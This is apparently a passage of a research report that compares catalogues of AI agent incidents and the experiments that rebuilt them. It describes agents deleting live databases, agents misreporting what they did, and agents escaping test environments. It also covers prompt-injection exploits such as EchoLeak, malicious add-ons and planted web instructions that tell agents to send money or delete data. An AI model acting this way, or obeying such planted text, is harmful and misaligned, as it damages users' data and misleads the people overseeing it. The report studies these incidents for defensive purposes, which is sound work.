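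## What the incident catalogues add up to

Three teams have counted harmful events involving AI agents, and the two most careful counts differ on who causes them. In the Agent Incident Registry, attacks and misuse make up 44 of the 81 cases in which a text- or code-generating system acted and somebody suffered real harm. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of 72 cases with real harm had no attacker. The third count, by the security company Cyera, has 188 cases without an attacker. The two research teams included different kinds of cases, which explains much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The two teams agree more about enterprise assistants that only read and answer. Researchers have often made such assistants leak data, but very few confirmed losses are on record.

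### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from vulnerability advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. After they merged 115 duplicates, 487 records remained, disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They admitted a record only if they could open a source and quote a sentence from it verbatim that established the event. They set aside another 52 leads because they lacked such a source.

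A quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but the claim may be wrong. One curator assigned the labels. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the labels, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent security products.

| Class | What it contains | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
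| In the wild | Observed attacks, misuse and campaigns | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | Failures and near misses with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Product flaws that somebody reported | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | Tests led by researchers | 86 | 3 |
| Total | | 487 | 184 |

Only 184 of the 487 records are harmful incidents, so counting them all as harmful would overstate the number more than two and a half times. Of the 184, 43 involve physical machines such as self-driving vehicles, which have little to do with a company's mail or code. These 43 cases appear to make up about half of the 87 realized safety failures.

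#### The five exceptions

On the registry's front page, Enkrypt AI states that a researcher's proof is "recorded, never counted as harm". Kumar and colleagues apply a slightly looser rule and count a disclosure or demonstration as realized if it had consequences for a real party. Five records qualify:

- Microsoft's Copilot returned private code and working keys from its cache.
- Somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorized package.
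- A researcher's code ran on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented.
- Researchers found 11,908 credentials that still worked, and the vendors concerned replaced or revoked keys.
- A package from a research test had more than 30,000 genuine downloads, and companies used it in their repositories.

The figure of 16 users matches O'Reilly's OpenClaw skill, which he used only to warn people. The label is defensible if unapproved code on a machine counts as a loss, as it did for Cline's users, but the loss was slight.

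The release token appears to be Cline's. The unauthorized release has its own entry in AI Incident Database's *npm registry*, which attributes it to an unknown actor. Under their rules, Kumar and colleagues record a reported flaw and a later attack campaign separately if the attack has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. If this record is Cline's, there is a good case for splitting it and putting the later release in the in-the-wild class. Currently, an analyst who searches only that class for attacks would miss one of the best-documented ones.

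#### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues also report a narrower group of 336 records. It contains only generative systems, and only cases in which the agent itself acted. Adding up the cells of their most detailed table gives:

| Class | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
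| Total | 336 | 81 |

The realized share is 81 ÷ 336, or 24%. It would be easy to quote this as the chance that an agent causes harm, or that an attack on one succeeds. It is neither, because the 336 are published reports and most of them come from people looking for flaws. Suppose researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same tiny share of real harm. The result would be

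(81 + 3) ÷ (336 + 242) = 84 ÷ 578 ≈ 15%,

although no company's agent would have become any safer.

One independent research site supplied 75 of the registry's 336 records, none of which involved realized harm. Excluding those records raises the share with realized harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The registry cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because it does not include the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they performed.

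The same problem affects comparisons within the group. The realized share is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval before they act, 24% for partly autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The catalogue still doesn't show whether approval prompts reduce harm, because only two of the 25 approval records describe an event in the wild or a safety failure. The rest are flaws and demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues gave each autonomy level in the full catalogue the same mix of classes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. They don't consider these figures reliable either, because two records are too few to support much.

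### ROGUE-AI

Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, published ROGUE-AI in November 2026. Their AI agents searched the web for incident reports and checked them against more detailed sources. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 244 passed the check. The researchers kept the 199 in which an AI agent chose an action that caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

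Of the 199 cases, 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products. Another 28 came from vendors' evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The pool includes escapes by agents from AI companies' test environments. These escapes can harm outsiders, but they are not compromises of a customer's agent.

The demonstrations and the real harm look very different:

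| | Demonstrated attacks (89) | Harm in the wild (72) |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 1 | 62 |
| Prompt injection | 76 | 2 |
| Data disclosed | 44, counting only prompt injection | 10 |
| Data lost | Not a leading result | 32 |

A hazard list based on the demonstrations would concentrate on leaks, while one based on real harm would start with deletion. In real incidents, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases), such as mistaking a live database for a test copy, and taking a drastic step with nothing to limit it (21). Neither requires a hidden instruction, so a filter for hidden instructions would not have helped.

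#### The matched controls

A news report may give the wrong cause for an incident, so Wang and colleagues tested the causes by experiment. They rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 versions. For nearly every version they also built a matched control, a copy with only the hazard removed.

In the rebuilt Replit deletion, the agent's task is to fix a broken search. If it runs the project's tests to check its work, the tests wipe the database they share with the live site. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. After each session, ordinary code inspects the database to see whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they have done. The effect of the hazard is

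effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions, a difference of nearly 18 percentage points. Across all five models, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with a hazard and in at most 1% of those without one. This is good evidence that the hazards cause harm in these test environments, since the copies with and without a hazard differed in little else. In seven versions, the control also differed in some other way, which may explain part of the effect there.

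The 18% to 33% range comes from sessions that each put an agent in a situation where another agent had already failed. Like the registry's 24%, it isn't a failure rate for companies' agents. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the deletion scenarios in two real products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in one scenario, where the agent copied placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals.

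Their other headline figure, an 89% reproduction rate across the 108 versions, should also be read with care, because a single harmful session was enough for a version to count as reproduced. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced 57 versions, and only 32 of those passed a statistical test against the control. Another 23 were reproduced only with older or weaker models, and 16 more after the researchers adjusted the version or gave the agent more turns. The 89% shows that most of the reported mistakes are possible for at least one model, not that current products still make them.

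#### Attackers did better with add-ons than with hidden text

The experiments also qualify the idea that attackers matter less than accidents. These are the harm rates with the hazard present:

| Model | No attacker | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection | Malicious or altered add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
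| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

The gap between accidents and prompt injection shrinks to one point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and malicious add-ons caused far more harm than either. Across all attacks combined, three of the five models did worse with an attacker than without one. So "most real harm had no attacker" describes the reports Wang and colleagues collected and doesn't mean that agents resist attackers.

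Some of the add-on results depend more on the add-on than on the model. In one scenario, much like postmark-mcp, the mail server added a hidden recipient to every message, so any e-mail the agent sent counted as harm. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in all 30 repeated sessions. A better model wouldn't prevent this, but a check outside the model might. In another scenario, an add-on's author changed its description after the user approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software compared a fingerprint of the description at each call.

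The prompt injection results include twelve rebuilt exploits of shipped products, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. They caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions, although the planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with usable logs. This is encouraging, but the models tested were released after the attacks were published, and a real attacker whose text fails can write another. Wang and colleagues reran eight of the exploits with changes such as restored product details, and five worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

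#### Warnings that name the consequence

An experiment by Wang and colleagues bears directly on how to word a hazard. They took the scenarios that each model failed most often, in which harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after every tool output. Harm still occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions when the note had no relevant content, and in 58% to 82% when it stated only the relevant fact. When the note also stated the consequence (for example, that the tests will drop the live database), Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%.

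A line in an STPA list already names both the hazard and the loss it leads to. Nobody has tested such lists as warnings, but a company could reuse their wording. The company would still need a control outside the model, because the remaining harm, at 62%, is high.

#### How far to trust labels made by models

The figure of 62 cases without an attacker depends on labels that language models assigned. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled each incident separately. They disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, more than half, and GPT-5.6-luna broke the ties. One of the researchers then checked the attacker and cause labels for 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with all of them. With only 30 incidents checked, the error rate for these labels could still be almost 10%.

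Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-luna label the 72 real-harm cases again without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed about whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. They report this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here p is 0.917 and κ is 0.68, which implies that c is about 0.74. Chance agreement is high because most of the cases have no attacker, so two careless labellers would often match. The second labelling was not fully independent either, since the same model had settled the earlier disagreements.

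The main result holds despite this uncertainty. Even if all six disputed cases moved in the same direction, the number without an attacker would be between 56 and 68 of 72, still a large majority. The count of two prompt injections is much less certain. The two labellings differed on the cause of 17 cases, so a few mistakes could double or triple the count, and it is safer to describe prompt injections as "few" than to give a number.

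### Why attackers lead in one catalogue and not the other

The registry's 81 realized cases are most comparable to ROGUE-AI's 72. Attackers or misusers account for 54% of the registry's cases and 14% of ROGUE-AI's. The registry's cases consist of 44 attacks or misuses in the wild, 34 safety failures and 3 others.

The rules differ most clearly on malicious owners. Enkrypt AI defines the in-the-wild class to include "misuse", and Kumar and colleagues' list of mechanisms covers agents that an adversary operates. Both descriptions would fit a group that uses its own coding agent to break into companies, as GTG-1002 reportedly did. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases because the agent did what its owner wanted, and they aren't compromises under this report's definition either. So some of the 44 are probably not evidence about the hazards of deploying an agent, but the published totals don't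 separate them.

This rule is unlikely to explain everything. For the registry to match ROGUE-AI's ratio of 10 cases with an attacker to 62 without, its 34 safety failures could go with only

34 × 10 ÷ 62 ≈ 5 attacks,

so about 39 of the 44 would have to disappear. Wang and colleagues also keep their ten attack campaigns from threat reports apart from the 72. If all ten belonged with the real harm, the ratio would be 20 to 62, and about 33 of the 44 would still have to go.

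Other differences have the same effect. Wang and colleagues require that the agent chose the harmful action, while Kumar and colleagues also accept automatic steps, such as an assistant loading an image without anyone clicking. Both teams had trouble separating choosing an action from merely being involved in it. Of ROGUE-AI's labels, its two models agreed least on whether the agent made a decision (κ of 0.65), and Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. ROGUE-AI's collection also ran about a month longer than the registry's, and 77 of the 90 incidents without an attacker in its pool come from 2026.

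The catalogues may also contain different events. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two older incident repositories. One had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both sets.

ROGUE-AI's figure is useful for studying what goes wrong when an agent makes a bad decision, and the registry's is useful for studying how agents feature in reported harm of every kind. But neither figure counts a theft like Drift, in which the intruder used the agent's token and the agent did nothing. Kumar and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, where the AI was the target, with 69 records and 29 realized harms. Wang and colleagues leave them out. A company that cited "62 of 72" as a reason to worry less about attackers would be relying on a count that excludes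 some of the largest confirmed thefts.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and judged 344 relevant to enterprises. In 188 of these, they found that an AI system had caused damage with no attacker involved. They don't describe the other 156, so these figures don't give a ratio of accidents to attacks.

Some of the figures in the count are inconsistent. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not the total of 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Their chart shows 69 deletions where the text has 65, and 10 cases of financial harm where the text has 19. A language model sorted the reports before people reviewed them.

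The count also includes stranded robotaxis and at least one case that looks like an ordinary security mistake. In the Sears case, an exposed database or interface reportedly revealed customers' records, which could have happened with any customer service software. Cyera sells security products, and a finding that existing security programmes overlook accidents by agents helps to sell them. That is a reason to check the count, which isn't reliable enough to use as a precise figure.

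Its broad pattern has better support. Deletion by coding agents is the largest group of severe cases in Cyera's data and is also prominent in ROGUE-AI. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, used a different kind of source, the public issue trackers where users of coding tools report problems. They filtered 16,586 issues with language models and then confirmed 547 safety failures by hand, of which 170 involved data loss and 101 a security breach. No attackers appear in these cases because they looked only for harm during ordinary use. The whole registry has only 92 safety failures, which shows how much a count depends on the source searched.

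Cyera and ROGUE-AI also both show a steep rise in reports. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump starting in December. They attribute the jump to companies letting agents act unattended. That may well be right, but more users and greater interest from journalists would produce the same increase.

| | Agent Incident Registry | ROGUE-AI | Cyera |
|---|---|---|---|
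| Starting material | 602 candidates | 253 incidents | 7,246 reports |
| Cases kept | 487 | 199 | 344 |
| No attacker, in the group closest to real harm | 34 of 81 | 62 of 72 | 188; other cases not described |
| Who labelled the cases | One curator, then a reviewer who saw the labels | Two models, with a third to break ties | A model, then manual review |
| Employer or publisher | Sells agent security products | University | Sells security products |

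### Enterprise assistants alone

Most of these totals come from agents that can run commands, so they shouldn't be applied to an assistant that only searches a company's documents and answers questions. In ROGUE-AI's pool, coding agents account for 21 of the 25 cases in which an agent acted on the wrong target, and an assistant with no way to delete a database can't repeat them.

ROGUE-AI lists 17 incidents in its enterprise setting, and 15 of them are prompt injections. Only two prompt injections in the whole catalogue caused harm in the wild, so at least 13 of those 15 did not. The enterprise setting therefore includes at most four real losses, counting two prompt injections and the two incidents with other causes.

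The registry shows a similar pattern. Kumar and colleagues label 83 of their 336 records as assistants, a category that includes EchoLeak but isn't limited to workplace products. Of these, 76 are disclosures or demonstrations, one of which has realized harm (most likely the Copilot cache). The other seven are three events in the wild, two of them with realized harm, and four safety failures, all with realized harm. Cyera doesn't count assistants separately, but its examples of exposed data include a confidential e-mail that an AI system summarized for the wrong person.

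For assistants, the catalogues support treating disclosure as the main hazard, based on many demonstrations and a handful of known losses. They can't show how many losses went unnoticed or unreported. Some of the known losses were leaks without an attacker, which a company may miss if it tests its assistant only with attacks. Kumar and colleagues match 434 of InjecAgent's 1,054 agent test cases to enterprise assistants, and every one uses a planted instruction. The freight company's H-1, about confidential mail reaching the wrong address, covers leaks with and without an attacker, so its tests should include ordinary requests that could expose a secret as well as hostile e-mails.

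## What the public record leaves out

ROGUE-AI's 72 cases of real harm include 32 with lost data and 10 with disclosed data. Both counts cover only cases that became public. A company soon notices that its database is gone, but it may never learn that somebody copied a mailbox. Disclosure could therefore be more common than data loss, despite its lower count.

### From a loss to a catalogue entry

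A loss can appear in a catalogue only if somebody notices it, traces it to the assistant or agent, and discloses it. A cataloguer must then find the disclosure.

| Step | Deleted database | Mailbox copied through an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The application stops working | Nothing stops working, and the mail is still there |
| Trace | The owner can read the agent's commands | The log shows an assistant reading mail it was allowed to read |
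| Disclose | Customers want an explanation for the outage | Perhaps only the company and the thief know |
| Catalogue | The owner's post names the agent | A breach notice may mention only "unauthorized access to e-mail" |

The people who lost data at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS published their own accounts. But Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft from its suppliers, and Context.ai's first investigation missed the stolen tokens.

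A company can know that data has leaked and still be unable to trace the cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. Without these records, investigators can mistake a leak that began with hidden text for an employee's error.

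Visibility is the chance that a loss passes all four steps:

v = n × t × d × c,

where n is the chance that somebody notices the loss, t the chance that they then trace it to the assistant, d the chance that they disclose it, and c the chance that a cataloguer finds the disclosure. Visibility can be low even if no single step is very unlikely. Four steps with a 56% chance each give about 10%, while a visibility of 90% requires more than 97% at every step.

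### How visibility changes the order

If a catalogue records R losses of some type, the implied total is R ÷ v. Suppose that 90% of data losses and 10% of disclosures become public:

32 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 36 data losses, and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 disclosures.

Both percentages are assumptions, chosen to show the effect. Which category is larger depends only on the ratio between them. Disclosures outnumber data losses if a data loss is more than 32 ÷ 10 = 3.2 times as visible as a disclosure. If the two are equally visible, data losses outnumber disclosures by 3.2 to 1. The percentages above make data losses nine times as visible, so disclosures outnumber them by 2.8 to 1.

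The threshold is uncertain because it is based on only ten recorded disclosures, and language models assigned the labels. It would be 4.6 with seven disclosures and 2.5 with thirteen.

A visibility of 90% is probably too high for deletions. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 170 data losses in the issue trackers of coding tools, more than five times ROGUE-AI's 32. The two teams counted different things, so the ratio doesn't measure visibility, but it suggests that many deletions are recorded only in bug reports. If only 20% of data losses became public, ROGUE-AI's 32 would imply a total of 160, and disclosures would outnumber data losses only if fewer than 6.25% of disclosures became public.

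No public data can settle these percentages, because measuring visibility requires a count of the losses that nobody saw. Ecologists estimate hidden populations by catching animals twice and checking how many turn up both times. The same method can be tried on the two incident repositories that the Carnegie Mellon team compared, which had 20 and 16 entries about agents and six in common:

20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53 incidents.

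The two repositories together list 30 incidents, so this would imply about 23 more. But the method assumes that every incident could have appeared in either repository, and a theft that nobody noticed can't appear in any repository. Measuring unnoticed thefts would require investigators to search the logs of a random sample of companies, including those that suspect nothing.

### Planted text is not yet an attack that worked

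Security researchers also count attempts, which doesn't require a victim to come forward. Prompt injection causes a loss only if someone plants instructions, an agent reads them, the agent follows them, and the resulting action harms someone. Nearly all published counts cover only the first step.

In April 2026, Google reported a 32% rise in malicious instructions on web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages, for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model classified the results, and people checked them. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google found only a few instructions aimed at stealing data, all unsophisticated, and saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

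An independent study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Results from two other internet-scanning services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these were attempts to extract data, and nine of those targeted the model's own setup instructions. Most of the total has little to do with theft, since many of the other injections came from website owners who wanted to detect bots or keep AI systems from copying their content.

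Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases in March 2026. One page told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another told them to delete their database. Unit 42 rates severity by what the page's author intended, because defenders can see little of what succeeds, so it can rate a page "critical" even if no agent obeyed it. The team also found a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts meant to get it past an AI ad reviewer. It describes such attacks as "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer.

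Later reports describe more attempts aimed at money. The security company Forcepoint found ten new sets of planted instructions, whose aims included fraud and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) says one of them seemed designed to find out which AI systems would respond. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects organized tooling. In July, Zscaler reported the fake documentation page and the DeBank imitation. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection, which is evidence that they are preparing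 to plant instructions.

The best figures on how often models follow injected instructions come from a test by Khodayari and colleagues. They gave 13 models web pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text. It was 0.2% for unprocessed pages, but a quarter of those runs ended in errors because the pages were too long for some models. In six runs, a model identified the injection and still followed it. The models had no tools, so the only possible harm was a spoiled summary.

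| Stage | Best public evidence | Who could measure it in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody plants text | 12,075 injections in about half of one web snapshot | The company or its mail provider |
| An agent reads it | Tests only | Whoever keeps the log of what the agent retrieved |
| The agent obeys | 81 of 5,200 summaries in a test | Whoever keeps the log of the agent's actions |
| Somebody suffers a loss | A few cases, such as the Grok transfer | The victim, if it notices |

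These web searches also miss the places that matter most for a workplace assistant. EchoLeak's instructions arrived by e-mail, ForcedLeak's through a form and CamoLeak's in a proposed code change. Common Crawl doesn't collect e-mail or pages behind a login, and it contains little social media, where the Grok message appeared. A hostile website can also hide its instructions from crawlers by showing them only to AI agents. The figure of 13 is therefore weak evidence about how often attackers target assistants that read company mail.

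### Which losses somebody has to report

Under most disclosure laws, whether an incident must be reported depends on the harm, the kind of data or the kind of company. None of the main laws requires a report merely because an outsider took over an assistant.

| Scheme | Who reports | What requires a report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Private companies; smaller thefts |
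| US state breach laws | Companies that hold residents' personal data | An outsider obtains listed kinds of data, such as social security numbers | Most contracts, source code and business plans |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Nearly all leaks, payments and deletions at a customer |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious harm as the Act defines it | Most office assistants; compromises without such harm |
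| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Volunteers | The contributor's own decision | Anything nobody chooses to submit |

Securities filings are public, and companies must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. But neither these filings nor state breach notices has to name the assistant, so people cataloguing AI incidents may miss them. MITRE's scheme shares anonymized reports among contributors, so an incident reported there may never reach a public catalogue.

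Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a report when a defined harm occurs, not when somebody compromises a system. Flaws such as EchoLeak, ShareLeak and Reprompt fall outside it unless they produce such harm. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An assistant that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that summarizes mail normally doesn't. The provider has to make the report but may not know what a customer lost. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers more leaks because it applies to personal data in any system, but regulators don't routinely publish the notices they receive.

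Suppose the freight company is privately owned in the United States and its mail assistant sends the newest customer contract to a stranger. If the contract contains no personal data, no rule in the table would normally require a report, although the contract might require the company to tell the customer. If the assistant also sent drivers' Social Security numbers, state law would require the company to notify the drivers. Even then, the duty begins only when the company learns of the leak, so stricter reporting rules can't reveal a leak that nobody has noticed.

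### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, published in September 2026, proposes a list of information to collect when somebody attacks an agent. Its two lead authors drew it up with 23 experts from universities and companies. The list has three parts:

- The agent's history: its messages and reasoning, the data it read and wrote and where that data came from, and how much it could do without approval.
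- The agent's abilities: its tools and each use of them, its effects on the operating system, the identity and tokens it used, and who delegated the task.
- Any other agents involved: how the designer arranged them, which ones actually ran, and what messages they exchanged.

For several of these items, Pustozerova and colleagues ask for both the design and what happened in practice. For example, a report on the deletion of Yue's mail would omit the hazard if it described only her instruction to wait for approval.

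The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants material gradually. In the Drift case, a six-month log would only just have covered the period from the intruder's first known entry to the discovery of the thefts.

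Fuller logs create their own risks. A compromised agent could alter them, so Pustozerova and colleagues want tamper-resistant storage. An attacker might also cause an incident to force a company to reveal secrets in its report. They therefore separate what a company should log from what it should publish, and suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of free text. They cite European aviation law, which makes reporting compulsory, requires names to be removed, and protects people who report from punishment.

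The proposal would help most with tracing attacks. In an EchoLeak theft, for example, a record of what Copilot had retrieved would show the stranger's e-mail behind it. The proposal would help less with Drift, where the agent did nothing and only the identity and token entries would be useful. The list also has no entry for what the victim lost or who confirmed it, so a catalogue built on this list alone couldn't separate grade 4 from grade 5. The omission may be reasonable, since Pustozerova and colleagues want to add the list to existing reporting schemes. They call their proposal preliminary and haven't decided which items should be compulsory.

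### Easier methods, or thefts nobody sees

There are two main explanations for the small number of confirmed losses from prompt injection. Attackers may have easier methods, or they may be using prompt injection without anyone noticing.

The confirmed thefts support the first explanation. Stolen Drift tokens gave access to bulk records at many companies, while an EchoLeak e-mail could obtain only what Copilot retrieved for one employee's question. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which covers a report by the security foundation OWASP, says attackers have learned that the easiest way to compromise an agent is to poison something it trusts. ROGUE-AI's experiments support this, with malicious add-ons causing harm far more often than injected text. Google also says that attackers weigh the resources an attack takes against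 what they gain, and that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even when compromised.

The headline of Help Net Security's article seems to contradict this, because it attributes most failures to prompt injection. The article bases that claim on OWASP linking prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, but those categories classify risks and don't count losses.

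Pustozerova and colleagues also favour the first explanation, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 that found attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks optimized against a model. This evidence applies less to prompt injection, which doesn't take the specialist skill that optimized attacks do, because anybody can write an instruction in an e-mail. The studies also came out before most companies had agents worth attacking.

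The best-confirmed theft, the Grok transfer, fits the second explanation because it took place on a public social network and a public blockchain, where strangers could reconstruct it. A theft through a company's mail assistant would leave traces in private logs, and vendors that report no exploitation rarely say how they searched for it. But the first explanation also predicts a cryptocurrency theft, because thieves go where money is easy to take.

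The thief's motive probably matters more than either explanation allows. Someone who wants a ransom or a buyer has to reveal the theft, as the person offering Vercel's data did. If criminals were extorting many companies with data stolen through their AI assistants, some cases would probably have become public. A spy, or a competitor who wants one contract, has good reason to keep the theft secret. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence against large thefts for profit by this method, but poor evidence against small, targeted ones.

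Some observations would help to decide between the explanations:

| Observation | Result if attackers prefer easier methods | Result if thefts go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor searches old logs with a method that finds the researchers' own tests | No other attacks | Attacks by unknown outsiders |
| Mail providers count instructions planted in company mailboxes | Few, mostly tests and advertising | Many that ask for data to be sent out |
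| Companies replace long-lived tokens with short-lived ones | Attackers turn to prompt injection, and its losses rise | Little change in losses through prompt injection |
| Companies keep better logs of what assistants read and send | Few new cases | Many new cases, some of them old |
| Companies put decoy passwords in mail that an assistant can search | Nobody tries them, or login records show another break-in | An outsider tries one, with no sign of another break-in |

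The freight company could set up a decoy itself by putting a false password in an old message and an alarm on the account it appears to open. But one company would learn very little if no alarm went off. Suppose one company in a thousand suffers such a theft each year, and half of the thieves try the password. A hundred companies would then expect 0.05 alarms a year in total, while 10,000 would expect five. A mail provider or an insurer with thousands of customers is therefore much better placed to run the test.

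## Setting weights for hazard identification

Specialists disagree about whether counts of past cases should influence hazard identification at all, even when the counts are adjusted for hidden losses. Safety engineers who use STPA start from unacceptable losses and leave out likelihood. Security teams that practise threat-informed defence prioritise observed attacks. Others take the precautionary view that records of older models and patched products reveal little about the next deployment.

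### Starting from losses

The *STPA Handbook* argues that nobody should ignore a hazard because its likelihood is low. Its example is a chemical company that had treated a catalyst as inert since the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and the company's plants had two explosions related to it. The engineers who designed the company's next plant still assumed the catalyst was inert and left it out of their risk assessment. That plant later had a serious accident involving the catalyst.

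Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) adds two cases in which her team compared STPA with an official risk assessment. The assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated a loss of communications as relatively unlikely, although one had contributed to a fatal friendly-fire accident in 1994. In the second case, a naval vessel was put into service based on the official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson says the collision sounds like a scenario that STPA had identified and the vessel's managers had ignored. She calls her evidence anecdotal, and she developed STPA, which did better in these comparisons. But the catalyst case is a good argument whichever method an analyst prefers.

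The main objection is that three connected agents can easily produce more scenarios than a team has time to examine. Leveson accepts that teams need priorities. She ranks losses by severity and replaces likelihood with the strength of the potential controls, which ranges from a design that eliminates the cause down to reliance on training. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis she supervised, also replaces probability with the effectiveness of mitigation.

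With AI agents, however, it is hard to judge how strong a control is without looking at attacks. Aim Labs got past all three of Microsoft's defences in Copilot. Zhang and Jiang tested a safety gate that caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of criminal requests, but only 4 of 27 in a benchmark of prompt injections. The catalogues don't help much either, because for 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found no information in the sources on how controls performed. They also note that people seldom report a control that held. An analyst who follows Leveson's approach therefore still needs evidence from attacks.

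### Starting from observed attacks

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by MITRE, describes its approach in *threat informed defense is a mindset* (2025) as aligning defences with real-world observations of how attackers work. The group relies on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour against ordinary computer systems. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) extends the approach to systems that use AI.

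The best argument for it is practical. Nobody can defend against every technique in ATT&CK, as the group points out in *Published Projects*, so it ranks techniques by their prevalence, whether many attacks have to pass through them (choke points), and whether defenders can do anything about them. Microsoft defines prevalence as how frequently attackers use a technique over time. The group also argues, in *What is Threat-Informed Defense?*, that knowledge of attackers' behaviour stays useful because the behaviour is stable across attackers and over time. An attacker can switch to a new server in minutes but takes longer to learn a new way of breaking in. On this view, a company with a new assistant should look at token theft before hidden text, because thieves used stolen tokens against Drift's customers and Vercel.

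The observations used to set weights may be incomplete. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources of statistics and found that a third of the techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue appeared in none of them. Attackers may not use those techniques, or they may use them without anyone noticing, which could easily happen with a theft through a mail assistant.

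The Center for Threat-Informed Defense ranks methods of attack, while STPA lists the states that a company must prevent. The two approaches conflict only when somebody uses the ranking to shorten the list.

### Distrusting the record

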